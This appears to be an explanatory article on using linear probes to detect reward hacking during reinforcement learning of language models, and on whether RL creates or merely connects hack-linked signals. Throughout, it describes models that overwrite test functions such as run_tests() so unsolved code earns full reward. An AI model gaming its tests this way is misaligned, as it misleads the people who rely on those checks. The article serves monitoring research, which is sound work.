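# Linear probes for reward hacking: telling what RL added from what the model already represented

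## Reward hacking, linear probes and the question of where a signal came from

A linear probe is a simple classifier that predicts a property of a text from the numbers a language model computes while processing it. Researchers use these probes to study reward hacking, in which a model collects reward during reinforcement learning (RL) without doing the intended task. Some inputs make hacking possible or easy, such as a prompt that leaks the answer. A probe on the trained model can sometimes identify these inputs almost without error. To tell whether RL taught the model to recognise them, researchers also need to probe the same model before RL, because it may already have represented the difference.

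### Rewards computed by a program

In RL, a model writes an answer, the answer receives a number called the reward, and a training algorithm adjusts the model's weights to make high-reward answers more likely. For code and mathematics, a program can compute the reward. In *From Rebound to Remedy*, Wu and Tang (2026) trained two small language models this way on programming problems. Code received 0.5 if it compiled and another 3 only if it passed every test.

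Their training algorithm was GRPO (group relative policy optimization), which Shao and colleagues introduced in *DeepSeekMath* (2024). GRPO samples a group of answers to one prompt. The reward program scores each answer. The algorithm then reinforces the answers that scored above the group's average and weakens those below it. The quantity that does the work is the advantage of each answer:

advantage = (reward − group mean) / group standard deviation

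Suppose the model writes four programs that all compile, and one passes the tests. The rewards are 3.5, 0.5, 0.5 and 0.5, with a mean of 1.25 and a standard deviation of about 1.30, so the successful program gets an advantage of about +1.73 and the others about −0.58 each. Bottman and Oblomkov (2026), in *Honesty Is a Race*, don't divide by the standard deviation, but they still compare each reward with the group's mean.

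This arithmetic does not record how a program got its 3.5. In one of Wu and Tang's settings, the model had permission to overwrite `run_tests()`, the function that checks its code, although the prompt never suggested doing so. Both models ended up replacing the checks with print statements that cannot fail. The reward program then gave full reward for unsolved problems, and GRPO reinforced the trick as it would have reinforced a correct solution.

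In *Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation*, Beigi, Jin and Huang (2026) define reward hacking using two rewards. The proxy reward is the one used in training, while the gold reward measures the intended task and is never used in training. A hack is an answer with a high proxy reward and a low gold reward. For one set of test cases, they define this as a proxy reward of at least 0.8 and a gold reward below 0.1, both on a scale from 0 to 1.

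The input often shows whether a hack is available. This section uses a made-up set of coding prompts as an example. Half of them state that the test file is writable, and the other half state that it is read-only. After RL, the model overwrites the tests in the first half and solves the problems honestly in the second. The word "writable" is a hack-linked signal, meaning a property of the input that correlates with reward hacking. Detecting this signal is different from detecting a hack, because the signal is present before the model produces any output and a model could ignore it.

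### What a linear probe reads

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and passes them through a stack of layers. At each token position it keeps a long vector of numbers, and each layer adds its output to that vector. This running sum is the residual stream, and its values are the activations that most probes read. In Llama-3.1-8B, one of the models Tsatsos (2026) studied in *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation*, the vector has 4,096 entries.

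One text therefore yields many vectors, one for each combination of layer and token position, and a researcher has to choose among them. Beigi and colleagues use the last token of the prompt, before the model begins its reply. Tsatsos averages over the last eight tokens of the prompt. The position matters because, in these models, the activations at a token depend only on that token and the ones before it. Activations at the end of the prompt reflect only the prompt and the model's weights. Activations at later tokens also reflect the reply up to that point, which may include a partly written hack.

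Write h for the vector at the chosen layer and position. A linear probe computes

score = w·h + b

where w is a vector of weights as long as h, w·h is the sum of the products of their matching entries, and b is a single number. Higher scores mean "signal present". Alain and Bengio introduced the method in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes* (2016). The language model itself stays fixed throughout; the researcher fits only w and b, from examples with known labels.

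There are two common ways to fit a linear probe. Logistic regression converts the score into a probability, 1/(1 + e^(−score)), and searches for the w and b that make the known labels most probable, usually with a penalty on large weights. The other method computes w directly as m₁ − m₀, where m₁ is the average activation of the examples with the signal and m₀ is the average of those without it. Setting b = −w·(m₁ + m₀)/2 makes the score zero at the midpoint between the two averages. Wu and Tang use this kind of difference for their concept directions, taken over pairs of sentences that differ in one concept.

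As Tsatsos points out, the score depends only on the component of h along w. Activations can change a lot in directions orthogonal to w without changing the score. The model may also represent the same information along another direction, which this probe would miss.

### Scoring the probe

With 4,096 weights and only a few hundred labelled examples, some choice of w and b will almost always separate the examples perfectly, even if someone has assigned the labels by coin toss. Success on the examples used for fitting is therefore no evidence that the probe has found a real signal, so the probe has to be scored on held-out data, meaning examples that played no part in the fit. Holding out individual prompts may not be enough, because near-copies of them can remain in the fitting set. Tsatsos holds out whole groups of prompts that share telltale words.

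Even when a probe succeeds on held-out data, it may have learned the task itself rather than revealed structure in the representation. Hewitt and Liang raised this problem in 2019, and *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) raises it again. It applies to any single probe, whether the model is probed before or after RL.

The usual measure of success is AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), the chance that a random positive example scores above a random negative one. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1.0. Suppose three prompts with the signal score 2.1, 1.4 and 0.3, and two without it score 0.5 and −1.0. The positive prompt scores higher in five of the six positive–negative pairs, all except 0.3 against 0.5, so the AUROC is 5/6, or about 0.83.

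Acting on a score also requires a cutoff above which the probe raises a flag. In the example, a cutoff of 1.0 flags two of the three positives and neither negative. Adding 1 to every score leaves the ranking and the AUROC of 0.83 unchanged, but the same cutoff now flags all three positives and one of the two negatives. Shire and Kim (2026) base their study, *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates*, on the fact that AUROC doesn't involve a cutoff and so cannot detect a shift that moves harmless prompts above one.

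### Two models and two kinds of probe

The starting model is the checkpoint (a saved set of weights) from which an RL run begins, and the RL-trained model is the same model after that run. The starting model may already have had training beyond pretraining. Wu and Tang began with models that the developers had already tuned to follow instructions, and for most of their runs Bottman and Oblomkov did further fine-tuning of their own before RL. Bottman and Oblomkov use "base" for whatever model RL starts from, while Tsatsos uses it for the model before instruction tuning. Anyone who compares the RL-trained model with a model from before the starting checkpoint will attribute to RL the effects of every training stage in between.

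A researcher can probe the second model in two ways. One is to fit a new probe on each checkpoint's own activations. This refit probe tests whether the checkpoint carries the signal along any direction that a linear classifier can find. The other is to fit a probe on the starting model and apply it to later checkpoints with w and b unchanged. This frozen probe is a stricter test, because the signal must still lie along the direction that worked before RL. (If the fitting procedure rescaled the activations first, the frozen probe keeps the old rescaling too, as in Tsatsos's experiments.)

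### The disputed inference

The argument at issue runs in three steps.

1. The RL-trained model hacks when the hack-linked signal is present.
2. A linear probe on the RL-trained model detects the signal almost perfectly.
3. Therefore RL installed the signal.

Both premises can be true and the conclusion false. Step 3 is a claim about a change, so testing it requires measurements of both the starting model and the RL-trained model. Let A₁ be the probe's AUROC on the RL-trained model and A₀ the AUROC of a probe fitted in the same way on the starting model. On this measure, RL can have added at most A₁ − A₀ to detectability. Step 2 gives only A₁, say 0.99. If A₀ is 0.5, the gain is 0.49, nearly the whole available range. If A₀ is 0.99, the gain is zero. Step 2 is consistent with both cases, and a better probe or more test prompts won't distinguish them as long as all the activations come from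 the RL-trained model.

In the made-up case, a high A₀ would be unsurprising. The two halves of the prompt set differ by one word, and training a model to predict text probably teaches it to carry information about whether a file is writable forward to later tokens, because that information helps predict what comes next. This still needs to be tested, since the starting model could lose the information well before the position where the probe reads.

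Step 1 makes the conclusion look better supported than it is. If the starting model solved the problems honestly and the RL-trained model overwrites the tests, RL certainly changed something. But the hack requires at least two things. The model has to represent that the file is writable, and that representation has to influence what the model writes. RL could have built both, or it could have changed only the second, so that a distinction the starting model already represented now determines whether the model solves the problem honestly or rewrites the test file. GRPO does not favour either outcome, because its reward depends only on the answers. Both histories would produce the same behaviour in step 1 and the same probe score in step 2.

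Researchers still disagree about how much RL creates in general. *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) describes the existing accounts as seemingly contradictory, and its results tend to support the view that RL mostly draws out what a model could already do. A general tendency would not settle a particular case. It might change how likely a high A₀ seems, but A₀ is easy to measure.

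Published claims about origin can rest on more than the three steps. Beigi and colleagues, who compare successive checkpoints on the same fixed prompts, argue that RL on an exploitable reward "induces" an internal capability to judge correctness, predict what the grader will accept and reason about the gap between the two. They write that RL induces this capability in their summary of the main finding, but that it amplifies one in their abstract. These are different claims about the starting model, because a capability must already exist to be amplified. The word "installed" is loose in the same way.

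### Origin and monitoring

A reader may have a scientific interest in where the representation came from, or a practical interest in whether the probe would make a good monitor, an automatic check that runs alongside the model and raises an alarm. These two questions call for different evidence.

When a probe is used to detect reward hacks, it hardly matters whether RL added the representation it reads or the starting model already had it. In 2024, researchers at Anthropic reported linear probes with AUROC above 99% on "sleeper agents", models deliberately trained to behave dangerously when a trigger appears. *Monitoring Emergent Reward Hacking During Generation via Internal Activations* (2026) proposed reading activations while a model writes and estimating the probability that the text in progress is a reward hack. Such a probe is useful if it catches hacks in deployment at a tolerable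 rate of false alarms, including some that a check that takes less compute would miss.

Conversely, RL might build a new representation of writable test files. That would be an interesting finding about training, but the probe that reveals it might still be pointless as a monitor because searching for the word "writable" would work just as well. The probe would also flag every prompt with a writable test file, including those where the model goes on to solve the problem honestly.

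A developer can judge a monitor on the RL-trained model alone, with realistic inputs and a fixed cutoff. The starting model may still be worth probing, because if the signal is already readable there, a frozen probe can be in place before the RL run begins. It can then flag prompts where a hack is available, starting from the first training step. Catching the hacks themselves would take a separate check on what the model does with those prompts.

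## What "RL installed the signal" can mean

A researcher who writes that RL installed a hack-linked signal could mean any of four things:

- RL added information about the signal to the model's activations.
- RL made the signal linearly decodable, so that a linear probe can now recover it on held-out data and could not before.
- RL strengthened or moved a representation that a linear probe could already read.
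- RL left the representation alone and connected it to behaviour, so that a difference the model already represented now changes what it writes.

A near-perfect probe on the RL-trained model is compatible with all of these except added information, which a short mathematical argument almost entirely rules out.

### Why RL cannot add information about a fixed prompt

Let x be the prompt and h the activation vector that the probe reads. Let Z be 1 if the prompt says the test file is writable and 0 if it says the file is read-only. The mutual information I(Z;h) is the number of bits by which knowing h reduces uncertainty about Z. In the made-up prompt set, each label covers half the prompts, so the initial uncertainty is one bit. Reading the prompt removes all of it, so I(Z;x) = 1.

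The model computes h from x and its weights, and it has no other source of knowledge about Z. The data processing inequality, a standard theorem of information theory, says that no computation on x can yield more information about Z than x already contains:

I(Z;h) ≤ I(Z;x)

The inequality holds for any weights, so both models have the same ceiling of one bit.

A ceiling alone would still allow the starting model's activations to carry 0.3 bits and the RL-trained model's to carry 1. Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, ruled this out for the language model BERT by assuming that no two sentences produce the same activations. The activations then identify the sentence and everything it determines, so the inequality becomes an equality. Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible*,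 proved the assumption for standard text-generating models. If the weights start random, two different prompts give different activations at the last token with probability one, and any finite number of gradient descent steps preserves this. The team also ran billions of comparisons on six models and found no two prompts with matching activations.

So I(Z;h) is one bit both before and after RL. The proof assumes smooth components and the ordinary text-prediction loss, and rounding numbers to low precision can break it, so it does not strictly cover a GRPO run on real hardware. The ceiling holds without these conditions. If a starting model seems to have lost the word "writable" by the end of the prompt, it has most likely kept it in a form that a linear probe can't use.

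### Information that a linear probe can use

Nikolaou and colleagues also gave an algorithm for recovering the prompt from the model's activations. It works from left to right, trying candidate tokens at each position until the activations they produce match the observed ones. A linear probe, by contrast, computes only one weighted sum of the activations. *Recovering Input Text from Hidden States* (2026) states that the activations determine the input and that the difficulty is computing it efficiently.

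To measure what a limited reader can extract, Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, begin with a family V of permitted predictors, which here would be the linear probes. Let H_V(Z|h) be the lowest average value of −log₂(probability given to the correct label) that any predictor in V achieves when it has h, and H_V(Z) the lowest it achieves without h. The usable information is

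I_V(h→Z) = H_V(Z) − H_V(Z|h)

V-information is ordinary mutual information if V contains every possible predictor. If V is restricted, computation can increase V-information. For example, an encrypted message contains all the information in the plain text, but almost no reader can use it until someone decrypts it. The data processing inequality still holds because, as *Data Checklist* (2024) explains, such processing creates no information and only makes existing information more usable.

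A variant of the made-up prompts shows how RL could do this. Suppose the prompts describe the test file as "writable", "not writable", "read-only" or "not read-only", and the starting model's activations at the end of the prompt contain just two relevant entries. Entry a is +1 for the word "writable" and −1 for "read-only". Entry b is −1 if the description contains "not" and +1 otherwise. The file is writable exactly when a = b.

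A linear score w₁a + w₂b gives the two writable prompts opposite values, ±(w₁ + w₂), and the two non-writable prompts opposite values, ±(w₁ − w₂), so its AUROC is exactly 0.5 for any weights. If RL leads the model to compute the product ab and store it as a third entry, a probe on that entry has an AUROC of 1.0. The mutual information is one bit before and after RL, but the information usable by a linear probe rises from zero to one bit. To say that RL made a signal linearly decodable is to claim this kind of change, in which the model now performs a step that the probe could not.

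Pimentel and colleagues recommend using the most powerful probe available to estimate mutual information. That is right for their purpose. But a powerful enough probe would score perfectly on the model both before and after RL, so comparing the scores wouldn't help determine whether RL added the signal. Linear probes can score differently on the two models, which makes the comparison informative.

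Their own experiments show how far a fitted probe's estimate can be from the true value. With multi-layer probes for parts of speech, they recovered more information from BERT than from simple word vectors in only five of eleven languages. In several of the others, the estimate for BERT was lower, which is impossible for the true values under their theory. They attribute this to the difficulty of learning the mapping from limited data, and they recommend that researchers study "ease of extraction" instead.

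### Three labels that are easy to confuse

The argument so far concerns a property of a fixed text. A probe for reward hacking can be trained to predict any of three labels, and only two of them are properties of a fixed text.

The cue label records whether the prompt contains the hack-linked signal. The prompt alone settles it, so it is the same for both models.

The output label records whether a given reply is a hack. The prompt and reply together determine the label, given a way to check the intended task. If both models read the same prompt and reply, the data processing argument still applies, with the prompt-reply pair in place of x.

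The forecast label records whether the model will hack in the reply it is about to write. Its value depends on the policy, the probability distribution over replies that the model's weights define. On the same prompt, the starting model might overwrite the tests once in a thousand attempts and the RL-trained model nine times in ten, so identical text gets a different forecast label for each model. The labels also depend on how the RL run happened to go. *SimHack* (2026), which tries to predict when hacking will set in, treats the onset as a probability distribution because repeated runs of one recipe can follow different courses. It also reports that a policy with a higher hacking rate before RL can take substantially longer to reach the point where hacking dominates.

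The starting model's activations can predict what the RL-trained model will do, sometimes very well. Among 100 of the made-up prompts, suppose 50 have a writable test file and 50 have a read-only one. The RL-trained model overwrites the tests on 45 of the writable prompts and on none of the others. The starting model never overwrites anything, but its activations encode which files are writable. A probe trained on those activations, with the RL-trained model's later behaviour as the label, might learn only to recognise writable files. It would then give the same high score to all 45 hacked prompts and 5 of the 55 unhacked ones, and the same low score to the other 50. Counting ties as half, the AUROC would be (50 + 2.5)/55, or about 0.95.

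This happens because the prompt influences both the starting model's activations and the RL-trained model's reply. It can happen even if the starting model had no disposition to hack, since the probe learned the link between writable files and overwritten tests from labels that came from the RL-trained model. If chance in sampling decides which 5 writable prompts do not lead to a hack, no probe trained only on prompt activations can do better, whichever model supplies them.

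With the cue label, a high score on the starting model therefore shows that the signal was readable before RL, but with the forecast label, it may show only that the signal was readable and that the RL-trained model's behaviour follows that signal.

### Patterns in the probe scores

The table below uses the cue label and invented AUROC values. The probe reads the answer position, which is the last token of the prompt.

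| Pattern (invented values) | Starting model, refit | RL-trained model, refit | RL-trained model, frozen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 0.995 | 0.996 | 0.994 |
| Moved | 0.995 | 0.996 | 0.70 |
| Strengthened | 0.80 | 0.99 | 0.80 |
| Newly decodable | 0.52 | 0.99 | 0.50 |

If the scores for each class follow a bell curve and both curves have the same width, an AUROC of 0.80 corresponds to class averages about 1.2 standard deviations apart, 0.99 to about 3.3, and 0.996 to about 3.8.

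In the unchanged row, RL did not measurably improve how well a linear probe can read the signal. A probe trained before RL works as well as one trained after it, and a difference of 0.001 or 0.002 between their scores would usually be noise.

In the moved row, the signal is as readable as before, but mostly along a different direction. The frozen probe's score of 0.70 corresponds to a gap of only about 0.7 standard deviations. If the activations vary equally in all directions, the old and new directions are nearly 80 degrees apart. A researcher who ran only the frozen probe might report that RL had damaged the representation, and one who ran only refit probes would miss the change in direction.

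In the strengthened row, the signal was partly readable before RL and is almost fully readable after it. The frozen probe stays at 0.80, so the improvement must lie along directions that probe ignores. RL could also widen the gap along the old direction, in which case the frozen probe would improve too, to something like 0.99.

Only the newly decodable row supports the claim that RL made the signal linearly decodable, and only at the position probed. The starting model might represent the signal clearly at the word "writable" but fail to carry it to the end of the prompt in a linear form. RL would then have changed how the signal reaches the end of the prompt. Position can matter a good deal. In *RLVR Sharpens the Pencil, Not the Mind*, Bangera and Gupta (2026) planted arithmetic errors in a model's worked solutions and probed for them at several positions. In one set of runs, the average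 AUROC was 0.998 at the corrupted number and 0.933 at a later number that depended on it.

Their main result resembles the unchanged row. They followed a small model through 13 checkpoints of RL on school mathematics, fitting new probes at each checkpoint, and the probes for one type of error scored between 0.798 and 0.840 throughout. The same method did detect change at the final answer token, where a probe distinguished early checkpoints from late ones with an AUROC of 0.93. But the first checkpoint was already 200 steps into RL, so a representation that formed during those steps would appear to have been there from the start. And because they refitted the probes each time, the scores don't show whether the representation stayed the same or moved. They expect error probes fitted on the base model to transfer to later checkpoints, but testing this would require a frozen probe.

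Real results can also fall between the rows. In *Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training*, Ravulapalli and Chadha (2026) used probes to decode which of several items a prompt had paired with a given name, at successive steps of a GRPO run on code. Accuracy fell from 0.864 to 0.714 for the frozen probe and to 0.792 for the refit probe. The pairing became somewhat harder to decode linearly, and the original probe direction lost more accuracy than the refit one. They warn that the gap between the two probes does not cleanly separate lost information from rotation. They also acknowledge that their public release lacks some files needed to reproduce the results.

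### Why none of these patterns shows use

Every number in the table measures whether an outside classifier can recover Z, not what the rest of the model does with it.

An example adapted from Ravulapalli and Chadha shows this gap. Suppose the model's final activation is h = Z, and the model chooses between solving the problem honestly and overwriting the tests. It gives each option a number, called a logit, and picks the option with the larger logit. Before RL, the honest option gets 0 and the hack gets Z − 2. The hack's logit is −1 or −2, so the model always chooses the honest option, even though a probe on h identifies every writable prompt.

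Suppose RL now changes only the last step, so that the hack's logit becomes 4Z − 2. The logit is 2 when the file is writable and −2 when it isn't, so the model hacks exactly when it can. The activation h hasn't changed, so refit and frozen probes both score 1.0 before and after RL, as in the unchanged row, even though RL has connected the signal to behaviour.

If the model samples its choice instead of always taking the larger logit, the connection already existed in a weak form before RL. The chance of a hack is 1/(1 + e^(−logit)). Before RL, that is about 27% on writable prompts and 12% on read-only ones, and afterwards it is about 88% and 12%. Sampling is the more realistic case, since GRPO can only reinforce a hack that the model sometimes samples.

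The other rows are not decisive either. RL could move or even create a representation as a by-product of some other change, and the model's replies might not depend on it. Even if hacking clearly follows the word "writable", the model may rely on a second copy of the information along a direction that the probe does not read. Testing whether the replies depend on the representation requires altering it and recording what happens to them.

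### What to expect before measuring

The wider dispute over how much RL creates affects how surprising each row of the table would be.

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, compared models before and after RL using pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts at a problem succeeds. If a model solves a problem with probability p on each attempt, pass@k is 1 − (1 − p)^k, so a model with p = 0.01 nearly always fails on a single attempt but succeeds within 256 attempts about 92% of the time. The RL-trained models did better at small k, but the starting models overtook them at large k. On one mathematics benchmark, a starting model with 32 billion parameters solved around 9% more problems than its RL-trained version at k = 128. Yue and colleagues concluded that the starting models could already produce the reasoning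 that the RL-trained models used.

Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining*, accept that pass@k often falls at large k but dispute what this implies. If a model solves a problem once in eight attempts, its estimated pass@256 is already almost 1. Further training on that problem cannot raise the figure, but it can make the model's replies less varied and cause it to fail other problems it could solve before. In their run, the late epochs raised pass@1 from 37.3% to 37.7% and cut pass@256 from 75.2% to 70.6%. A fall in overall pass@256 can therefore hide gains on individual problems. Some problems that the starting model failed in all 256 attempts became solvable during training.

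The clearest case of RL adding something new comes from a setting small enough to check completely. In *How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training*, Abdulsalam, Patel and Saxe (2026) trained a model from scratch on simple symbol-rewriting rules. Before RL, the model never succeeded in 1,024 attempts on the two hardest groups of test problems. After RL, it could solve such problems within 16 attempts by merging several rules into single valid steps. The model had learned the rules in pretraining and learned to merge them during RL. The negation example above is similar because it also combines existing parts in a new way.

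*Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) describes 13 internal features that RL "appears to construct from scratch", because they show little or no activity in the first RL checkpoints and are significant by the end. This suggests that RL created the features, but a linear probe might still have found the same information in the early checkpoints, represented in some other way. *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026), an overview of the field, attributes many of the conflicting findings to differences in how well the starting model already suits the task.

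Most of this evidence concerns what a model can write, but a cue probe tests only what it represents. Chan, Chen and colleagues (2026) provide more relevant evidence in *Do Reasoning Models Enhance Embedding Models?*. They fitted a linear classifier for news topics on a model's activations before further training and applied it unchanged afterwards. The classifier transferred better after RL than after supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to imitate example answers. RL also preserved the overall arrangement of the activations, though it considerably changed which texts lay closest to one another. The RL and fine-tuning comparisons started from different models, so training method wasn't the only difference between them.

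The unchanged or moved row is therefore more likely to apply to a cue as plain as the word "writable". The odds are more even when the model has to infer the cue, for example that a test suite has no negative inputs and so lets a wrong program pass. In that case, the starting model may represent the parts of the cue without having combined them.

Even a real gain in decodability may come from a training stage before RL. Ravulapalli and Chadha also probed the four public checkpoints of OLMo-2-7B. Probe accuracy rose from 0.787 to 0.953 with supervised fine-tuning, then levelled off through the later stages, which included RL.

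## Choosing checkpoints, texts and labels

Comparing a probe's scores before and after RL isolates the effect of RL only if nothing else differs between the two measurements. Whether that holds depends on the choice of checkpoints, texts, labels, train-test split and token position.

### Which checkpoints to compare

Comparing the RL-trained model with the checkpoint just before RL avoids crediting RL with earlier gains, such as the gain from supervised fine-tuning in OLMo-2-7B. But a high probe score on that checkpoint doesn't show that the signal came from pretraining, since fine-tuning may have added it.

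Separating the stages requires at least three checkpoints: the pretrained model, the instruction-tuned model from which RL starts, and the RL-trained model. A fourth should come from a control run with the same starting model, problems, algorithm and number of steps, but no loophole. RL on programming problems changes a model in many ways unrelated to hacking, and the control model undergoes those changes too. For example, probes refit on each checkpoint might score 0.70 on the pretrained model, 0.95 on the starting model, 0.96 on the control and 0.97 on the model that learned to hack. Of the total rise of 0.27, 0.25 came before RL and 0.01 came with ordinary RL. Only the remaining 0.01 could be due to the loophole, and a difference that small may be noise.

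Wong, Engels and Nanda (2026), in *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL*, trained Qwen3-4B, a model with about 4 billion parameters, both with and without a loophole. They used GRPO on medium and hard LeetCode programming puzzles, and told the model in each prompt that a function called `run_tests()` would evaluate its code. An answer that defines its own `run_tests()` replaces the real tests. This loophole and the rewards are the same as in Wu and Tang's setting.

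All ten runs with the loophole ended in hacking. On an easier set of problems, only 60% of runs did, so a single run is weak evidence about what RL does in general. Researchers should repeat both the hacking run and the control with several random seeds, which determine the order of the training data and other random choices.

The control run for this environment is a flawed comparison for probes. Only the runs with the loophole have the extra sentence in the prompt, so the two kinds of run differ in what the model reads as well as in what earns reward. A probe might score higher on the hacking model simply because that model saw the sentence throughout training. Wong and colleagues have a cleaner control in another environment, where the model writes short biographies. Both runs there use the same prompts and differ only in how much weight the reward gives to detail. For the programming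 environment, a researcher could keep the sentence in the control and load the real `run_tests()` after the model's code, so that overwriting it has no effect.

A checkpoint's name can also mislead. Wong and colleagues call Qwen3-4B their base model, but its developers had already trained it to follow instructions and released the purely pretrained version as Qwen3-4B-Base. Wu and Tang chose two instruction-tuned models from before this kind of RL became routine, so that any hacking would come from the training they did themselves.

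### Which texts to run through both models

Texts for a cue label are easy to get because the researcher writes them. Half of the prompts include the signal, and the researcher runs the same set through every checkpoint.

An output label requires examples of hacks, and the starting model may produce very few. In an earlier version of the `run_tests()` environment, Qwen3-4B hacked or tried to hack in 0.09% of its answers before RL. At that rate, collecting 500 examples would take more than 550,000 answers. After RL, the model hacked about 79% of the time, so about 630 answers would be enough.

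If each model is probed on its own answers, both the weights and the texts differ, so a change in the probe's score could come from either. *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations* (Fel, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) separates the same two effects in a different setting, where training penalises a model according to a probe's score. One term in the paper's formula for the training update changes which texts the model tends to write, and another changes the score of a fixed text.

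A shared-text comparison isolates the effect of the weights. The researcher takes a prompt and a finished reply, feeds the same tokens to the starting and trained models without generating any new text, and records the activations at the same layer and position in each. Wong and colleagues use this method to measure what they call representation drift, which is a probe's score on the trained model's activations minus its score on the starting model's for the same responses.

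The replies can come from either model or from neither. Fel and colleagues took responses from the model before RL and ran them through later checkpoints. Beigi and colleagues built a fixed set of programming tasks paired with candidate solutions, including hacks, ordinary failures and two grades of honest solution. They kept the solutions fixed so that the probe would not become a detector of whichever exploit a checkpoint used most.

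The cost of this method is that one model's text can be unusual input for another. A reply that overwrites the tests is routine for the RL-trained model but very improbable for the starting model. A researcher can measure this as the average surprise per token,

surprise = −(1/T) Σ log₂ p(token t | prompt and earlier tokens)

where T is the number of tokens in the reply and p is the probability that the model assigns to each token. The effect on the starting model's score could go either way. If its activations reflect how unexpected the text is, and hacks are more unexpected than honest answers, a probe can separate the two without any representation of hacking. That would inflate A₀, the starting model's AUROC. But the starting model might also process unfamiliar text poorly, which would lower A₀ and make RL look more important than it was.

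Matching hacks and honest answers on their surprise under the starting model reduces the first problem. It also helps to include replies from a third source, such as human programmers or another model, and to report the AUROC for each source. If A₀ is high on every source, unusual wording is less likely to be the explanation.

Even a perfect shared-text comparison tests only whether a model recognises a hack that it reads, not whether it would write one. Cue probes at the end of the prompt mostly avoid the problem of unfamiliar text, because neither model wrote the prompt. (A purely pretrained model may still find the special markers of a chat format unfamiliar, so it is worth repeating the test in plain text.)

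Another way to get hacks from a starting model is to add an instruction to hack to its prompt, as was done for Terminal-Wrench, a public collection of command-line sessions by AI agents. The danger is that the instruction reveals the label. *Cheap Reward Hacking Detection* (Belenky, Itria and Johns, 2026) reports that a classifier using only word counts from a session's first two actions reached an AUROC of about 0.97.

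Deleting the instruction afterwards isn't enough, because the agents mention it in their own messages. Terminal-Wrench includes a version in which a language model rewrote those messages to remove references to hacking. Belenky and colleagues searched this version for remaining mentions of the assignment and dropped the 1,246 of 3,632 sessions (about 34%) that they flagged.

### Labels that reveal the author

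Suppose a researcher collects 1,000 answers from each model. The starting model's answers are all honest, while the RL-trained model's include 800 hacks and 200 honest answers. A probe that detects only which model wrote an answer gives all the RL-trained model's answers the same high score. It ranks each hack above the starting model's 1,000 honest answers and level with the RL-trained model's 200 honest answers. Counting each tie as half, its AUROC is (1,000 + 100)/1,200, or about 0.92, although the probe has learned nothing about hacking.

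There are two ways a linear probe can detect which model wrote an answer. The models' answers may differ in style, for example in how many comments the code contains. If the researcher also records each answer's activations from the model that wrote it, the weight changes from RL may shift all the RL-trained model's activations in a consistent direction, which the probe can easily find. Running every answer through the same model removes this shift but not the differences in style.

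Wong and colleagues assembled data of this mixed kind for one of their programming probes. They took answers to 704 held-out problems from the starting model and from three hacking runs at step 400, and labelled each answer by running the real tests. Since the starting model almost never hacks, nearly all the positive examples must come from the hacking runs, while the negatives come from both sources. The probe reached an AUROC of 0.983 on 1,577 test answers. The mixture makes some sense for their aim, which was to build a monitor for use during training. But the probe could have scored well partly by recognising which model wrote each answer, and the AUROC doesn't separate this from recognising hacks. It also doesn't measure linear decodability, because the probe includes a small neural network and its own attention step.

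The simplest remedy is to compute AUROC only among answers by the same author. In the invented example, this tests whether the probe ranks the RL-trained model's 800 hacks above its own 200 honest answers. The author detector's AUROC falls to 0.5 on this test. If a run leaves too few honest answers, more can come from the control run, which also used RL on the same problems. The hacks and the added honest answers still have different authors, but the two authors are more alike.

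Response length can also stand in for the label. Wong and colleagues first tried simple logistic-regression probes that read either the last token or the average over all tokens, and found them highly sensitive to response length and easy to evade as responses grew during training. Dilution could explain this for averages. If 20 tokens carry a sign of hacking, they make up 10% of the average in a 200-token response but only 2% in a 1,000-token one. A probe can also score well by detecting length rather than hacking if hacks are systematically shorter than honest solutions, as they may be when the fake test function contains only `pass`. To keep using a linear probe, a researcher can match the two classes on length or compare responses only within narrow length bands.

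The definition of a hack can also bring in the correctness of the solution. In the `run_tests()` environment, Wong and colleagues count an answer as a reward hack only if it overwrites the tests and the solution fails the real ones. An answer that overwrites the tests but also solves the problem gets a different label. A probe for the strict label can therefore improve its score by recognising wrong code as well as overwritten tests. When they used perfect labels to drop every strict hack from the training signal, four of ten runs still learned to hack, because answers that overwrote the tests without meeting the strict definition still earned reward. For a probe, it is cleaner to label the two properties separately and compare overwriting with not overwriting among solutions of equal correctness.

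The same solution can get different labels at different checkpoints. After recording a checkpoint's activations, Beigi and colleagues had the same checkpoint write an assessment of the solution. Two other language models then scored the assessment from 0 to 5 for signs of each capability, so the labels depend on what each checkpoint writes about the code. Such labels suit a study of how a model's assessments develop. Labels from running the tests are better for finding out whether the starting model already represented the difference between a hack and an honest solution, because they are the same for every checkpoint.

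### Splitting the data

All answers to one problem should go in the same set, either fitting or test. Wong and colleagues describe an 80/20 split but don't say whether they divided the data by problem or by answer. The size of their test set implies roughly 11 answers per problem. With a random split by answer, almost every problem in the test set would also appear in the fitting set, and the probe could score well by learning which problems tend to produce hacks. Wong and colleagues also chose the layer with the highest AUROC on the test data, which makes the reported score slightly optimistic. Choosing the layer on a separate validation set avoids this.

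The problems used for probing should also be new to the RL run. Otherwise, the RL-trained model will have practised on them and the starting model will not. Beigi and colleagues divided their tasks by problem into about 3,200 for RL, 450 for calibration, 450 for probing and 449 for the final test of behaviour. Every checkpoint should use the same split, so that each score refers to the same examples.

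A probe can memorise one exploit even when it is fitted and tested on different problems. In the `run_tests()` environment, some hacks leave the function empty, others print results without checking them, and others test only the examples given in the problem. A stricter test is to fit the probe on some of these types and score it on the rest. Beigi and colleagues left out whole families of exploits in this way and obtained AUROCs between 0.81 and 0.86. The wording of cues should also differ between fitting and testing. For example, a probe for writable test files should be tested on descriptions that were not used to fit it, such as "you may edit the tests".

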